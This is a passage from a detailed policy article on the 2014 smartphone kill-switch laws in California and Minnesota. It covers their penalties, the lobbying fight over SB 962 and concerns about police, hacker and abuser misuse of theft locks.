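200 × $2,500 = $500,000 at the most

If the chain learned of the problem only after selling 150 of the phones, the penalty would apply to the last 50 and would total $25,000 to $125,000. The highest penalty per phone is almost four times the full price of an iPhone 5, so knowingly selling phones without the lock would make little business sense.

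Only the state attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney can sue for the penalty. George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney who had sponsored the law, could therefore have his office enforce it. Customers cannot sue for the penalty, even if they are robbed of a phone that lacked the required lock.

Makers and operating system providers are expected to supply the lock, but the penalty applies to retail sales. A maker that sells only through other companies' shops therefore faces no penalty under this section. The pressure on it comes from retailers, who would have good reason to refuse phones without the lock.

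The law also protects retailers when a lock fails. If hackers find a way around the lock, a sale counts as a violation only if the maker or operating system provider had already told the retailer that the flaw could not be fixed. The same test limits civil claims against the retailer over the sale, though customers can still sue on other grounds, such as false advertising. These limits make sense because retailers don't control the software, but they also mean the law does little about locks that are merely weak.

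### The laws today, and the bills that failed

Neither law has changed in substance since 2014. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes lists only the 2014 act in the history of section 325F.698, and the 2025 version differs from the original only in minor spelling changes, such as "smartphone" as one word. California's section 22761 has the same wording in a December 2025 copy of the code as when the legislature passed it in 2014. That copy appears on Legalfina's page for the neighboring section on cordless phones, *Section § 22760*.

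Congress considered a national requirement twice. Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced the Smartphone Theft Prevention Act in February 2014, and José Serrano of New York introduced the same bill in the House. It would have required carriers to offer a remote function that could erase a phone and disable it on their networks worldwide, even if the phone was off, according to ProPublica's *S.2032* (2014). It would also have banned the manufacture or import of phones that could not support the function. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records that the bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and got no further.

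Klobuchar tried again in April 2015 with a bill closer to California's law. According to LegiScan's *US SB1076* (2015), phones would have had to prompt account holders during setup to enable the functions, and only the account holder could have opted out. The FCC would have set a common national framework and decided whether to include tablets. The bill also died in committee.

In September 2014, ISRI counted eleven kill switch bills introduced in six states that year, of which only Minnesota's and California's had passed. New York's bill would have allowed penalties of up to $3,000 per violation for repeated breaches, plus attorneys' fees. Illinois's bill, much like Minnesota's first House version, would have required a switch that made the phone completely inoperable, and free theft insurance if a phone lacked one. It lapsed when the legislative session ended in January 2015, according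 to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3539*. Its sponsor, Senator Toi Hutchinson, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB1300* (2015) a month later. That bill followed Minnesota's final wording almost exactly and added state rules on the feature, but it also failed to pass.

Other draft bills mixed the two models. A longer version of ISRI's item, ReMA's *Kill Switch Bills and Laws Spread in 2014* (2014), describes a Virginia bill for the 2015 session that covered tablets as well as phones. The bill required a reversible lock, as in California, but let companies either preload it with a setup prompt or offer it as a free download.

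Industry lawyers worried that each state would set a different standard. *Varied “Kill Switch” Legislation Could Balkanize National Mobile Device Markets*, an early 2014 article on the law firm Wiley's website, warned that inconsistent technical rules could make compliance difficult or impossible, and noted that some definitions were loose enough to cover cars and household appliances. The two laws that passed avoided both problems. Their definitions are narrow, and a phone that meets California's standard also meets Minnesota's as long as the lock is free, so a maker needs only one design.

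This also gave other states less reason to legislate. When Nevada's attorney general was drafting a bill, News & Review's *Smart kill switch?* suggested that the bill might be unnecessary by the time the legislature saw it. California had about 12 percent of the US population, and makers might prefer to build the lock into every phone rather than produce a separate version for states without a law. CTIA's commitment already covered new models for sale anywhere in the country.

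## Who backed the mandates, and why did carriers resist?

Prosecutors and police campaigned for kill switches for almost a year before Minnesota passed the first law, and consumer groups and city governments joined them. The carriers resisted, mainly through their trade association, CTIA. San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, accused the carriers of protecting their income from phone insurance. They did earn money from insurance, but the emails Gascón cited, while evidence that they turned the technology down, are not evidence of their motive.

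### The prosecutors' campaign

On June 13, 2013, Gascón and New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, launched the Secure Our Smartphones initiative, a coalition to press the industry for antitheft technology. A photograph in *US prosecutors push for anti-phone theft moves* (2013) shows Apple demonstrating Activation Lock three days earlier. Representatives of Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft met the prosecutors in New York on launch day. The campaign therefore first targeted the companies that made phones and their software, and later the carriers.

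Hawai'i Free Press' *Hawaii AG Joins 'Secure Our Smartphones' Initiative* (2013) reprints the announcement and the list of founding members. Besides Schneiderman and Gascón, the members included seven state attorneys general (Minnesota's among them), eleven district attorneys, the police chiefs of Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia, and Consumers Union, the consumer group behind Consumer Reports. Mark Leno, who introduced California's bill eight months later, was also a founding member.

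At first the coalition relied on persuasion. New York's comptroller, who oversaw the state's pension fund, wrote to the heads of the four companies as a shareholder and asked what each was doing "to protect its brand". The coalition's five stated aims did not include a new law. One was a kill switch that would permanently disable stolen phones. Another was to find out how the economics of phone theft had affected the industry's decisions, so the prosecutors suspected a financial motive from the start.

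London's mayor joined the initiative in August, according to the Mayor of London's *Boris Johnson Joins International “Secure Our Smartphones” Initiative* (2013). In November, attorneys general from 29 states, Guam and Puerto Rico wrote to Google, Motorola, Microsoft and Samsung. They warned that antitheft features might not be very effective if owners could opt out or had to pay, and noted that South Korea reportedly already required a permanent kill switch. California's law eventually required much less.

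### Samsung's offer to the carriers

Samsung first responded to Activation Lock with LoJack, antitheft software from the Canadian company Absolute Software. Part of it was in the phone's firmware, so it survived even if a thief reinstalled the operating system. Owners controlled LoJack through an app and usually paid $30 a year for it. Absolute would also try to recover a stolen phone, or pay the owner up to $600.

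John Livingstone, Absolute's chief executive at the time, told Computerworld that Samsung took a cheaper version to the five largest US carriers in September 2013. Samsung would preload the software and let owners disable a stolen phone for free, and only those who wanted the recovery service would pay. Samsung needed the carriers' approval because they sold most phones in the US and could refuse preinstalled apps. Livingstone said the carriers weren't interested. A few Samsung models shipped with the firmware part, which did nothing unless the owner downloaded the app and subscribed.

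Apple did not have this problem. Ojas Rege of the mobile software company MobileIron noted that Activation Lock worked "without the carriers having to do anything".

Gascón made the carriers' refusal public on November 18, 2013, naming AT&T, Verizon, Sprint, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular, according to *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones* (Collins, 2013). His evidence was emails between a Samsung senior vice president and a software developer. According to one from August, Samsung had already installed the kill-switch software on some phones that were ready to ship, and carriers had ordered Samsung to remove it as a standard feature. Samsung officials had also told Gascón's office in July that carriers were resisting kill switches.

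The dates do not quite match, because the August email describes a removal that came before the September offer Livingstone remembered. Samsung may have tried more than once. In both accounts, Samsung wanted to preload the software and carriers stopped it.

Verizon gave Computerworld three explanations. It first said that no manufacturer had made a free kill switch available to it. When pressed, it acknowledged that it had evaluated a free Samsung app, but said Samsung had concluded that technical and logistical problems remained. It later denied rejecting the software and said the app "did not pass the evaluation process". The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the other two, which differ on who found the app inadequate.

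There may still have been technical problems. Security experts working with the prosecutors had started trying to defeat Samsung's and Apple's locks in July and were still trying in November. Samsung did not publicly support Gascón's account either. It called the press reports "unfair" and said the carriers had agreed to support a free and secure kill switch, according to CDRinfo's *Attorney General Requests Information From Wireless Carriers*. But Samsung depended on those carriers to sell its phones, so it had good reason to be polite about them. By the following April, two of the carriers were about to sell phones with Samsung's Reactivation Lock.

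### Were the carriers protecting insurance income?

Gascón said the emails suggested that carriers had rejected the software so they could continue to "shake down their customers for billions of dollars" in insurance premiums. No carrier was a party to the emails, as Collins reported. *New York Wants to Know Why Carriers Nixed Kill Switch* (Zeman, 2013) described them as emails between Samsung and the carriers, which would have made them much stronger evidence. A Samsung executive would know what the carriers had ordered the company to do, but could give only a secondhand account of their reasons. The emails are therefore good evidence that carriers refused the software, especially alongside Livingstone's account, but weak evidence of why they did.

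In December 2013, Schneiderman wrote to the carriers' chief executives and gave them until the end of the month to explain the business reasons for their decisions. The carriers had all refused at about the same time, and he wanted to know whether they had discussed it with one another, with CTIA or with Asurion, which provided their phone insurance. Collusion would have been more serious than each carrier protecting its own income. But Samsung had taken the same proposal to all five, which is a simpler explanation for the timing.

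Carriers had a financial interest in phone insurance. Smith's *Consumers Save $2.5 Billion A Year* cites an estimate by the trade publication Warranty Week that customers of the four largest carriers paid $7.8 billion in premiums in 2013. Policies cost $7 to $11 a month, and customers who made a claim could still have to pay up to $200 toward a replacement. CIO reported that Asurion's chairman and a senior executive of Assurant, another phone insurer, sat on CTIA's board.

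However, $7.8 billion greatly overstates what the carriers stood to lose. Customers paid that amount, while the carriers received a payment from Asurion for each policy they sold. Asurion also said that about 60 percent of claims were for lost phones, so theft accounted for at most about 40 percent. Fewer thefts would have saved the insurer money on claims, so insurance would have become less profitable only if enough customers responded by canceling their policies or choosing cheaper ones.

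Supporters of the mandate also cited a $30 billion market in replacing lost and stolen devices. Leno told the Senate that ending the robberies would hurt the industry's "bottom line". Most of that money probably came from replacing lost devices rather than stolen ones. The campaign's figure of 113 smartphones lost or stolen every minute comes to about 59 million a year, while Consumer Reports estimated that thieves took 1.6 million in 2012. The two figures come from different studies, but together they imply that less than 3 percent of the missing phones were stolen.

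The carriers said they were worried about security. In a June 2013 filing to the FCC, CTIA argued that hackers could take over a permanent kill switch and disable the phones of customers, police officers and defense officials. The filing predates Samsung's September offer and Gascón's accusation, so CTIA did not invent the objection to answer them. CTIA was also responding to a real demand, since prosecutors had asked for a permanent switch. It preferred its own remedies: the shared blacklist, apps that customers could download and tougher penalties for altering a phone's serial number.

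Carriers may also have wanted to keep control over who could deny service to a phone. In the same filing, CTIA wrote that operators had always wanted that power to be "in the network and not in the mobile device", according to Computerworld. A blacklist leaves the power with the carriers, while a lock like Apple's gives it to the owner and the phone maker. Carriers might have disliked such a lock even if they had sold no insurance.

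The security argument doesn't fully explain the Samsung refusal. Customers could already subscribe to LoJack on Samsung phones, and CTIA encouraged them to use apps that locked and erased phones remotely. Preloading the software would have exposed more phones to any flaw in it, but the carriers evidently accepted the technology when customers had to find it themselves. Leaving it to customers was also the arrangement least likely to reduce theft, and so the least threatening to insurance sales. This fits Gascón's theory, but the industry may also have disliked being told what to install.

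Gascón had accused the carriers. Rege thought the resistance arose because manufacturers cared most about creating the next great feature, not because of profit. Asurion said it did not object to a "properly implemented" kill switch, and in April 2014 it signed the industry's commitment to provide one.

### The voluntary commitment of April 2014

By spring, California, Minnesota, New York, Illinois and Congress were all considering kill switch bills. On April 15, CTIA announced its Smartphone Anti-Theft Voluntary Commitment. The industry later reused this pledge to describe its baseline tool to Minnesota. In *Wireless industry makes anti-theft commitment*, Collins (2014) wrote that the industry had "somewhat reversed course".

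Under the pledge (CTIA, 2014), phone makers and operating system companies would offer a free antitheft tool on new models first made after July 2015, and carriers would allow the tool to be available and fully usable. This only partly removed the obstacle Samsung had met, because the tool could be "preloaded or downloadable". A carrier could keep an antitheft app off its new phones and still honor the pledge, as long as customers could download it. Fourteen companies signed at first, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the four largest carriers, and LG and ZTE had joined by June.

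Gascón and Schneiderman welcomed the pledge but said it fell short because owners would still have to seek out the tool and turn it on, which Gascón called "a losing strategy". The staff of the California Assembly's business committee later compared locks to vaccines, which may stop a disease from spreading only when 80 to 95 percent of people are vaccinated.

Other politicians were satisfied. In Illinois, Senator Toi Hutchinson had her own bill pending but said, "We got the kill switch technology solution we wanted." Both sponsors of Minnesota's bill praised the industry in CTIA's press release. One, Representative Joe Atkins, said there that he had always been open to the industry's ideas, although Government Technology reported that CTIA had lobbied against kill switch bills and submitted written testimony on Minnesota's.

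The law Minnesota passed a month later requires little more than the companies had promised. Its main addition is that they can't back out. The main fight was in California, where Leno and Gascón wanted more.

Telecommunications analyst Jeff Kagan thought the industry would not have made the pledge without pressure from lawmakers and the public. The timing supports his view. CTIA had argued against a kill switch since the previous June and announced the pledge when Atkins expected Minnesota to pass its bill within days.

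### Who took sides on SB 962

The June 2014 analysis by the Assembly business committee's staff lists the organizations for and against Leno's bill, SB 962. Almost every part of California law enforcement supported it, including the statewide associations of district attorneys, police chiefs and sheriffs, and many police unions. The cities of Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley were in favor, along with the Bay Area's transit system, BART, and its police. So were the consumer groups Consumers Union, Consumer Action, the Consumer Federation of California and The Utility Reform Network. London's Metropolitan Police also sent a letter.

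The bill's opponents were mostly business groups, including CTIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, the California Retailers Association, and the technology associations TechNet, TechAmerica and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Sprint, T-Mobile, Motorola, Nokia and Huawei also opposed it under their own names. But the state's pawnbrokers and an association of Oakland merchants supported the bill, and Oakland's chamber of commerce had joined them by August.

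In a joint letter of May 8, opponents argued that the industry was already dealing with theft, that a lock switched on by default took away customers' choice, that different rules in each state would cause problems for manufacturers, and that the bill could harm consumers' security and public safety. The letter described a bill covering "all mobile devices" with a switch that made them "permanently inoperable", but by then SB 962 covered only smartphones and required a reversible lock. The opponents were partly objecting to the switch that prosecutors had asked for in 2013.

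### How the bill failed and then passed

Leno introduced SB 962 on February 6, 2014. It cleared its first committee but failed in the full Senate on April 24, when it received 19 of the 21 votes it needed, with 17 senators opposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Mandate for ‘kill switches’ in smartphones fails in Calif. Senate* (2014) reported heavy lobbying by the telecommunications industry and Microsoft. The Republican leader, Bob Huff, called the bill unnecessary because companies had promised nine days before the vote to provide kill switches voluntarily.

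The Senate agreed, 37 to 0, to let Leno try again. The dates and votes in this table come from LegiScan.

| Date in 2014 | Vote | Result | State of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1 | Senate energy and utilities committee | 6–2 | Covered tablets as well as phones |
| April 24 | Full Senate | 19–17, failed | Still covered tablets, with a January 2015 start and the lock on at sale |
| May 8 | Full Senate | 26–8 | Smartphones only, with a July 2015 start and a prompt at setup |
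| June 17 | Assembly business committee | 11–3 | Penalties only for knowing sales, and only public lawyers could sue |
| June 23 | Assembly utilities committee | 9–5 | Much the same |
| August 7 | Full Assembly | 53–20 | Exempted some older models and barred local rules |
| August 11 | Senate, on the Assembly's changes | 28–8 | Final version |

Thompson reports in *State Senate OKs Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Bill on 2nd Try* that Leno said the May amendments had removed Apple's and Microsoft's opposition. The best-known changes dropped tablets from the bill and delayed its start, but Leno had announced both before the April vote and still lost. The later date matched the month in the industry's pledge and let companies sell the phones already in their warehouses.

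The California Legislature's May text also made a less noticed change. It required a prompt at setup instead of requiring the lock to be on at sale, and it let shop staff disable the lock for a customer who asked. This concession probably mattered more to phone makers, because it brought the bill much closer to what Apple was already doing. Supporters were slow to acknowledge how much they had given up. Leno still said the switch would be on by default, and in June the Assembly committee's staff described the bill the same way.

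Of the six Democrats who voted no in April, five voted yes in May and one, Norma Torres, did not vote, according to the Consumer Federation of California. Another Democrat who had missed the April vote also voted yes in May. These six new yes votes would have been enough to pass the bill without any other gains.

The federation, which supported the bill, blamed the April defeat on campaign money. It quoted a Los Angeles Times column reporting that the telecommunications industry had given California's state senators nearly $1.4 million, half of it from AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile. The figures came from MapLight, a nonpartisan group that tracks political donations. But the money cannot explain why the five Democrats changed their votes two weeks later, when the carriers still opposed the bill, and the amendments are a better explanation.

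Some senators who voted for the bill in May still worried about its effect on retailers. One of them, Lou Correa, argued that retailers should not be penalized for phones they had neither built nor programmed. Leno agreed to consider a change, and by mid-June the bill penalized retailers only if they knowingly sold a phone without the lock. The California Retailers Association opposed the bill in June but does not appear on the California Senate Rules Committee's August list of opponents.

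The same happened with the phone companies. In June, the Assembly committee's staff asked how long makers would need to redesign noncompliant phones, and whether some would have to sell fewer phones in California in the meantime. The Assembly then added the exemption for older models. GigaLaw's *California Lawmakers Approve Smartphone 'Kill Switch'* (2014) credits this exemption and the removal of tablets with persuading several makers and carriers to drop their opposition. The exemption is the more likely reason for those that held out longest, because tablets were removed in May and Sprint, T-Mobile, Motorola, Nokia and Huawei still opposed the bill in mid-June.

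Complying was also becoming easier. Google and Microsoft announced their own kill switch plans on June 19, Fortune (2014) reported. By August, no individual company was still listed as an opponent. Gascón's office said that companies making 97 percent of the smartphones sold in the United States had withdrawn their opposition, according to a San Francisco Examiner article excerpted by the Consumer Federation of California.

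CTIA, the chambers of commerce and the technology associations never withdrew their opposition. Gascón's spokesman, Max Szabo, asked whether insurers were now hiding behind CTIA. But CTIA had another reason to keep opposing the mandates. It objected to each state making its own rules, even rules it could tolerate.

The ban on local rules answered part of that objection. Two days before the second Senate vote, San Francisco Supervisor London Breed had proposed a city kill switch ordinance that could have covered other mobile devices as well. The final bill barred such ordinances, which seems to have lost Leno the support of the League of California Cities. The League had written in favor of the bill in April but opposed it by August. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed the bill, for reasons mostly unrelated to the carriers' business.

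### What the public wanted

The most widely cited evidence of public support is a survey by William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University in Nebraska. In February 2014 Duckworth hired the survey company ResearchNow to question 1,200 smartphone users. Creighton's July announcement, *Study shows kill switch in mobile phones could save consumers* (2014), gives these results:

- 99 percent felt that carriers should give all customers the option to disable a stolen phone.
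- 83 percent believed that a kill switch would reduce phone theft.
- 93 percent believed that people should not have to pay extra for it.

The announcement calls Duckworth a "consumer advocate" and does not name a funder. The problem with the survey is its questions rather than its size, since a random sample of 1,200 would have a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. The first statement describes a choice left to the owner, with no stated cost or risk, and it is hard to think of a reason to refuse it. It does not mention a law, a lock that is on by default or the possibility of hacking. The Examiner nevertheless reported that 99 percent of the public backed laws requiring the technology.

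The survey does show that people wanted to be able to disable their own phones and expected to get this for free. This mattered because carriers were then refusing to preload a free version. The survey cannot show that the public wanted the state to require the feature, or would have accepted a switch that somebody else controlled. It was also unclear who would operate the switch. Duckworth told KIOS (2014), an Omaha radio station, that an owner would call the carrier, which would then "flip a switch", but Apple's lock did not work that way.

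Duckworth also estimated how much a kill switch would save consumers, and the March version put the total at about $2.6 billion a year. Americans spent about $580 million a year replacing stolen phones, most of which would be saved if theft fell sharply. They also spent $4.8 billion on phone insurance, and at least half of owners said they would switch to cheaper policies that did not cover theft, which would save another $2 billion.

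In July Duckworth raised the estimate to $3.4 billion, with $1.1 billion for replacements and $2.3 billion for insurance. The total rose mainly because Consumer Reports had nearly doubled its estimate of stolen phones, from 1.6 million in 2012 to 3.1 million in 2013. The replacement cost per stolen phone stayed at about $360.

These figures are a best case, because they assume that a kill switch would nearly end phone theft and that people would do what they said in the survey. More than two-thirds of the July total comes from insurance, and part of that isn't a gain. As Smith noted, the cheaper policies did not cover lost phones either, and lost phones made up most of Asurion's claims. An owner who switched would save on premiums but would have to pay to replace a lost phone. Asurion, by contrast, criticized the analysis for underestimating the number of thefts. Duckworth had no access to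 insurers' data.

Owners' use of the locks is better evidence than their survey answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that, before the laws took effect, many people who could have installed a kill switch app had not bothered. According to CTIA (2015), CTIA and its members revised their pledge in October 2015 to encourage wider use of antitheft tools, after the FCC's chairman asked them to. The chairman would have had little reason to ask if most owners were already using them. But once Apple had made its lock the default, the great majority of UK iPhone users kept it on.

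## Could police, hackers or abusive partners use the switch against an owner?

The people in Duckworth's survey wanted to be able to disable their own phones. Critics of the mandates said the police, hackers and abusive partners could gain that ability too. California's law restricts the police directly and limits the damage hackers can do. It does almost nothing about abusive partners, because it protects the "authorized user", who may be the abuser.

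### The BART shutdown

The fear that police would use the switch came largely from one evening in San Francisco. On July 3, 2011, a police officer for the rail system BART shot and killed Charles Hill at Civic Center station. Eight days later, protesters at the station blocked train doors, and one climbed on top of a train. BART counted 96 disrupted trains, about two-thirds of its rush-hour trains, and warned that people on crowded platforms could fall onto electrified track.

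Organizers planned another protest for August 11. The day before, BART police learned that the protesters would use their phones to coordinate teams on the platforms and report where officers were. On August 11, BART cut cell service at several underground stations from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m. In a statement the next day, BART (2011) called the shutdown "one of many tactics" to keep people safe. Phones still worked at street level, and BART put more than 120 extra officers and staff in the stations and on trains.

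BART argued that blocking cell service had not limited anyone's right to protest, because it did not allow protests on its platforms. In *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article, Nicole Ozer (2011) called BART the first known US government agency to block cell service to disrupt a political protest.

BART cut off cell service in its stations without disabling anyone's phone. According to San Francisco Bay View's *To silence protesters, BART pulls plug on cell phone antennas*, BART first claimed to have asked the carriers to cut service, then acknowledged that its own staff or contractors had shut off power to the antennas. A theft lock would have been less practical because it works through each owner's account, so someone would have had to identify every phone in the stations and send each one a command. The lock is better suited to disabling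 a particular person's phone.

### The court-order rule

California's legislature responded with a bill requiring a court order for such shutdowns. It passed both houses unanimously in 2012, with BART's support, but Governor Brown vetoed it. According to NBC Bay Area, he was concerned that having to apply for an order within six hours of a shutdown could "divert attention" from a real emergency. Brown signed a revised bill, *SB 380*, in September 2013.

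The revised bill had a simpler procedure and an exception for hostage situations, according to Techwire. The ACLU of Northern California, AT&T and the technology association TechNet were among its supporters, while the Los Angeles police officers' union opposed it. A year later, TechNet opposed the phone kill-switch bill and the police union supported it.

The new rule became section 7908 of the Public Utilities Code, which Public.Law reproduces. It barred state and local agencies, and phone companies acting at their request, from interrupting phone service to protect public safety or prevent illegal use unless a judge had first found that:

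- the service was probably being used, or would be used, for something unlawful;
- there would be serious, direct and immediate danger without the interruption;
- the interruption was narrow enough not to violate free speech or other rights.

The order also had to specify the customers or area affected, and the interruption had to end once the danger had passed.

An agency could cut service before getting a court order if there was an immediate danger of death or serious injury and no time to reach a judge. It then had to apply for an order within six hours, or within 24 if it explained the delay under penalty of perjury.

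BART would have had trouble using this exception, because it received its most detailed information the day before the protest and could have asked a judge.

### Why civil liberties groups still objected

Section 7908 took effect on January 1, 2014, five weeks before Mark Leno introduced SB 962. The final phone law applies that section to any government request to interrupt communications through the theft lock, so police could use the lock this way only with a court order or in an extreme emergency.

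The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, thought the emergency exception made this safeguard too weak. In an August 2014 article carried by Common Dreams, it argued that police could decide on their own that there was a danger and then disable every phone at a protest. The article appeared during the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, where police were ordering demonstrators and reporters to stop recording.

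CDT didn't mention how serious the danger had to be or that police would have to go to court afterwards. But its point about timing is good. BART's shutdown lasted three hours, so under the new rule it would have ended before the first deadline for applying to a judge. A court could still have ruled the shutdown illegal, but too late to help the people it had cut off.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected to the lock itself. EFF (2014) wrote to the Assembly business committee that SB 962 was "not explicit about who can activate such a switch". Section 7908 had set out a legal process for cutting off people's phone service, and SB 962 would supply the technical means. Owners could opt out, but EFF pointed out that people rarely change default settings. In a web post about the letter, EFF noted that section 7908 was due to expire at the end of the decade. SB 962 had no expiry date,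 so the ability to disable phones could outlast the legal limits on using it.

CDT had raised a similar objection in Minnesota that March. In a letter about the House's strict first bill, CDT (2014) warned that officials could take over a switch that was not limited to the phone's user. It added that makers might build the same switch into phones sold in China and other countries where governments were more likely to use it against protesters. The letter also explained how two of the bill's technical requirements could backfire:

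- Disabling a phone that was switched off would require a way to turn it on remotely. Hackers or the government could then use this to find out where its owner was.
- The bill required the switch to erase all data and also to be reversible. If that meant restoring the data, companies might have to keep a copy of everything on every phone.

Neither requirement became law.

Security expert Bruce Schneier (2013), in *Preventing Cell Phone Theft through Benefit Denial*, had doubts about private companies as well. He agreed that a kill switch would deter theft if thieves could not revive the phones and attackers could not use the switch to disable other people's phones. But he asked whether the public could trust media companies not to disable phones they suspected of sharing copyrighted material, or phone companies not to disable the phones of customers with overdue bills.

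### The reply from the law's owner-control rules

The California law's other clauses address much of this concern. The law requires a lock that disables a phone for an unauthorized user when the phone is out of the authorized user's possession, so the lock need not shut out a protester who is holding their own phone. If somebody did disable the phone, the protester must be able to restore it under the reversibility rule. Anyone worried about this can also turn the lock off beforehand.

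EFF was nevertheless right that the law specifies who may turn the lock off but not who may trigger it. In practice, Apple and Google require the owner's login, so police would need the owner's password or the company's help to trigger the lock. That is a real obstacle, but it depends more on how the companies have designed their systems and on their willingness to resist police requests than on the statute.

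Minnesota's law protects owners less than California's does. It has no rule about government requests and does not require the account holder's consent before a third party uses the feature, so CDT's objection about who controls the switch applies more strongly there.

Neither law fully addresses Schneier's worry about companies. California allows carriers and phone makers to offer other antitheft services alongside the required lock, and its court-order rule has never covered service interruptions under a customer's contract. Carriers can still cut off service to customers who have not paid, as they could before the phone law.

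### The rule moves and the phone law does not

The California Law Revision Commission's *Government Interruption of Communication Service* (2015) proposed several improvements to the court-order rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1034* (2017) then repealed section 7908 and put a new version in the California Penal Code, starting at section 11470. The code's *§ 11471* keeps the ban, the court-order rule and the emergency exception.

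The new version is stricter. A judge must also find that people will still have ample other means of communicating. When the shutdown affects particular customers, the agency must notify those it can identify, and anyone cut off can ask a court to restore service. If the shutdown would affect a whole area, *§ 11476* of the California Penal Code refers the matter to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which decides whether to ask the federal government to carry it out. The new version also has no expiry date, so the safeguard did not lapse in 2020 as EFF had feared.

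The rule is looser in other ways. A judge can now end a service permanently if it is probably part of a continuing criminal enterprise. The ACLU and EFF had objected to the search-warrant exception in the commission's draft, according to GovTech's *Advocacy Groups Ask State Commission to Modify Law for Restricting Communication Services*. The act still exempts interruptions caused by carrying out a search warrant, but this gives police no new powers.

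The 2017 act did not update the phone law to match, and the December 2025 copy on Legalfina still makes government requests subject to section 7908, which no longer exists.

This probably makes little difference for police acting on their own, because the Penal Code bars every state and local agency from deliberately cutting a customer's phone service for the purposes it lists, whatever method the agency uses. How the rule applies to Apple and Google is less clear. The Penal Code also restricts a "service provider" acting at an agency's request, but defines this as a company offering a phone service that must connect 911 calls. Carriers clearly fit the definition, but a company that only runs a theft lock may not. The sentence in the phone law avoided this problem by covering any government request that used the lock. A court might well read the old reference as meaning the new rule, but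 the legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number. Neither version of the rule covers federal agencies.

### The proposal to disable phones in prisons

EFF and CDT had also worried that officials would be more willing to disable phones once it was technically possible. In 2017 the FCC considered a proposal close to what they feared, which would have required carriers to permanently disable phones smuggled into prisons when a prison official asked. The FCC wanted the phones themselves to be unusable, so cutting off service would not have been enough.

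CDT and EFF (2018) objected that the carrier, rather than a court, would judge the official's request. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon had warned that the system might wrongly identify phones outside a prison as contraband. The owner of such a phone would lose it permanently, without warning or explanation. CDT and EFF wanted a court order first, and had similar concerns about reversible switches. California's Penal Code would not have required a court order, because it exempts measures against prisoners' phones from that rule.

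The proposal lacked the protections that made California's theft lock acceptable. An official would have triggered the switch, and the owner could not have reversed it. But there is little reason to think the theft laws led to the proposal. CDT and EFF cite a December 2010 federal report on technology for stopping prison phones, published before any state required a theft lock.

### Could hackers lock phones on a large scale?

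According to RCR Wireless, carriers repeated CTIA's 2013 warning about hackers when New York's attorney general asked why they had refused Samsung's software. IT Business Edge's *The Smartphone Kill Switch to Become a Reality* (2014) attributed the same concern to phone makers.

Some independent experts agreed. In a February 2014 article quoted by CDT and EFF, security researcher Marc Rogers wrote that the power to disable phones across a whole country would appeal to mischievous hackers, organized criminals and even terrorists.

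An attacker who wanted to lock many phones would have to break into the company's servers, find a flaw in how phones check commands, or collect a large number of passwords. In May 2014, while SB 962 was before the legislature, someone using the name Oleg Pliss locked iPhones and iPads in Australia and elsewhere through Find My iPhone and demanded money to unlock them. Apple said its service had not been breached and told victims to change their passwords, which suggests the attacker had obtained the passwords elsewhere.

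This was a small version of what CTIA had predicted, and it happened without a mandate, since Apple had introduced the feature by choice. Because the lock was reversible, owners who had already set a passcode could use it to unlock their devices. The permanent switch that prosecutors had originally wanted would have left the victims with useless phones. CTIA's objection was therefore much stronger against that proposal than against the law California passed.

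Reversibility would help the owner less if an attacker also took over their account and changed the password, because the owner would then have to convince the company that the phone was theirs.

Criminals also attack the locks to open stolen phones. In the same month as the Australian lockouts, the security company Intego relayed a report that two hackers had found a way to bypass Activation Lock and perhaps to obtain Apple account passwords. In 2019 a thief stole an iPhone from one of Rogers's children at San Francisco's Pride celebration. The phone had a strong password, face recognition and Activation Lock. The teenager noticed the theft within ten minutes, and the family put the phone into Lost Mode. Engadget reported that the thieves then used hacking tricks that fascinated and worried Rogers.

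Criminals have more to gain from defeating theft locks than from turning them on. A thief can unlock a stolen phone and sell it, but locking a stranger's phone makes money only if the owner pays a ransom, and a reversible lock gives the owner less reason to pay.

### Did the mandates freeze the technology?

EFF and CDT both argued that a legal requirement could keep an inferior lock in use. EFF counted more than 30 companies offering phone security tools, far more than the number of phone makers and operating system providers. If each maker chose one tool to satisfy the law, better tools from other companies might never be adopted. CDT expected companies to do the least the law allowed, and thought a short deadline would lead to sloppy work.

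The main locks have kept improving since 2014. Google introduced Factory Reset Protection after California and Minnesota had passed their laws and has strengthened it several times, and Apple has added Stolen Device Protection. California's law allowed these changes because it specifies what the lock must achieve but not how. Minnesota's requirement is so vague that it could hardly prevent any improvement.

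EFF's narrower point about outside companies is stronger. Almost all of these improvements came from Apple, Google and Samsung, and an owner whose phone comes with a free lock has little reason to look for another. But Apple had built in its lock before either law passed, so companies making independent tools would probably have struggled even without the laws.

The objection is stronger when a regulator chooses a particular product. The FCC's prison proposals included a system of radio beacons that would disable phones through built-in software. CDT and EFF warned that requiring such proprietary technology would discourage cheaper alternatives and give attackers a single target.

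### When the abuser controls the account

Shortly before the Senate's second vote on SB 962, CTIA argued in a memo to senators that the switch could endanger victims of domestic violence because abusers might trigger it remotely. Eric Rasmussen reported on the memo for the television station KTVU in *Smartphone “kill switch” bill facing unusual opposition*. Gascón called the argument "hiding behind battered women" and said that emergency calls would still work.

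Three senators' offices said that WEAVE, a nonprofit for abused women, had contacted them to oppose the bill, but WEAVE's director denied this and said the group had no position. Rasmussen found that Verizon had given WEAVE $24,500 in 2010 and 2011, and that an AT&T employee sat on its board, though AT&T said she did not represent the company there. Kathy Black, who ran a San Francisco shelter, had seen nothing to suggest the bill would make victims more vulnerable than anyone else.

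The danger CTIA described is real, though its commercial interest was a good reason to examine the claim carefully. A theft lock checks whether someone has the right login, not whether that person is the one who carries the phone. If one partner buys a phone, sets it up with their own account and gives it to the other, the buyer can track, lock or erase it. The other partner cannot turn off the lock or set up the phone again without the buyer's password.

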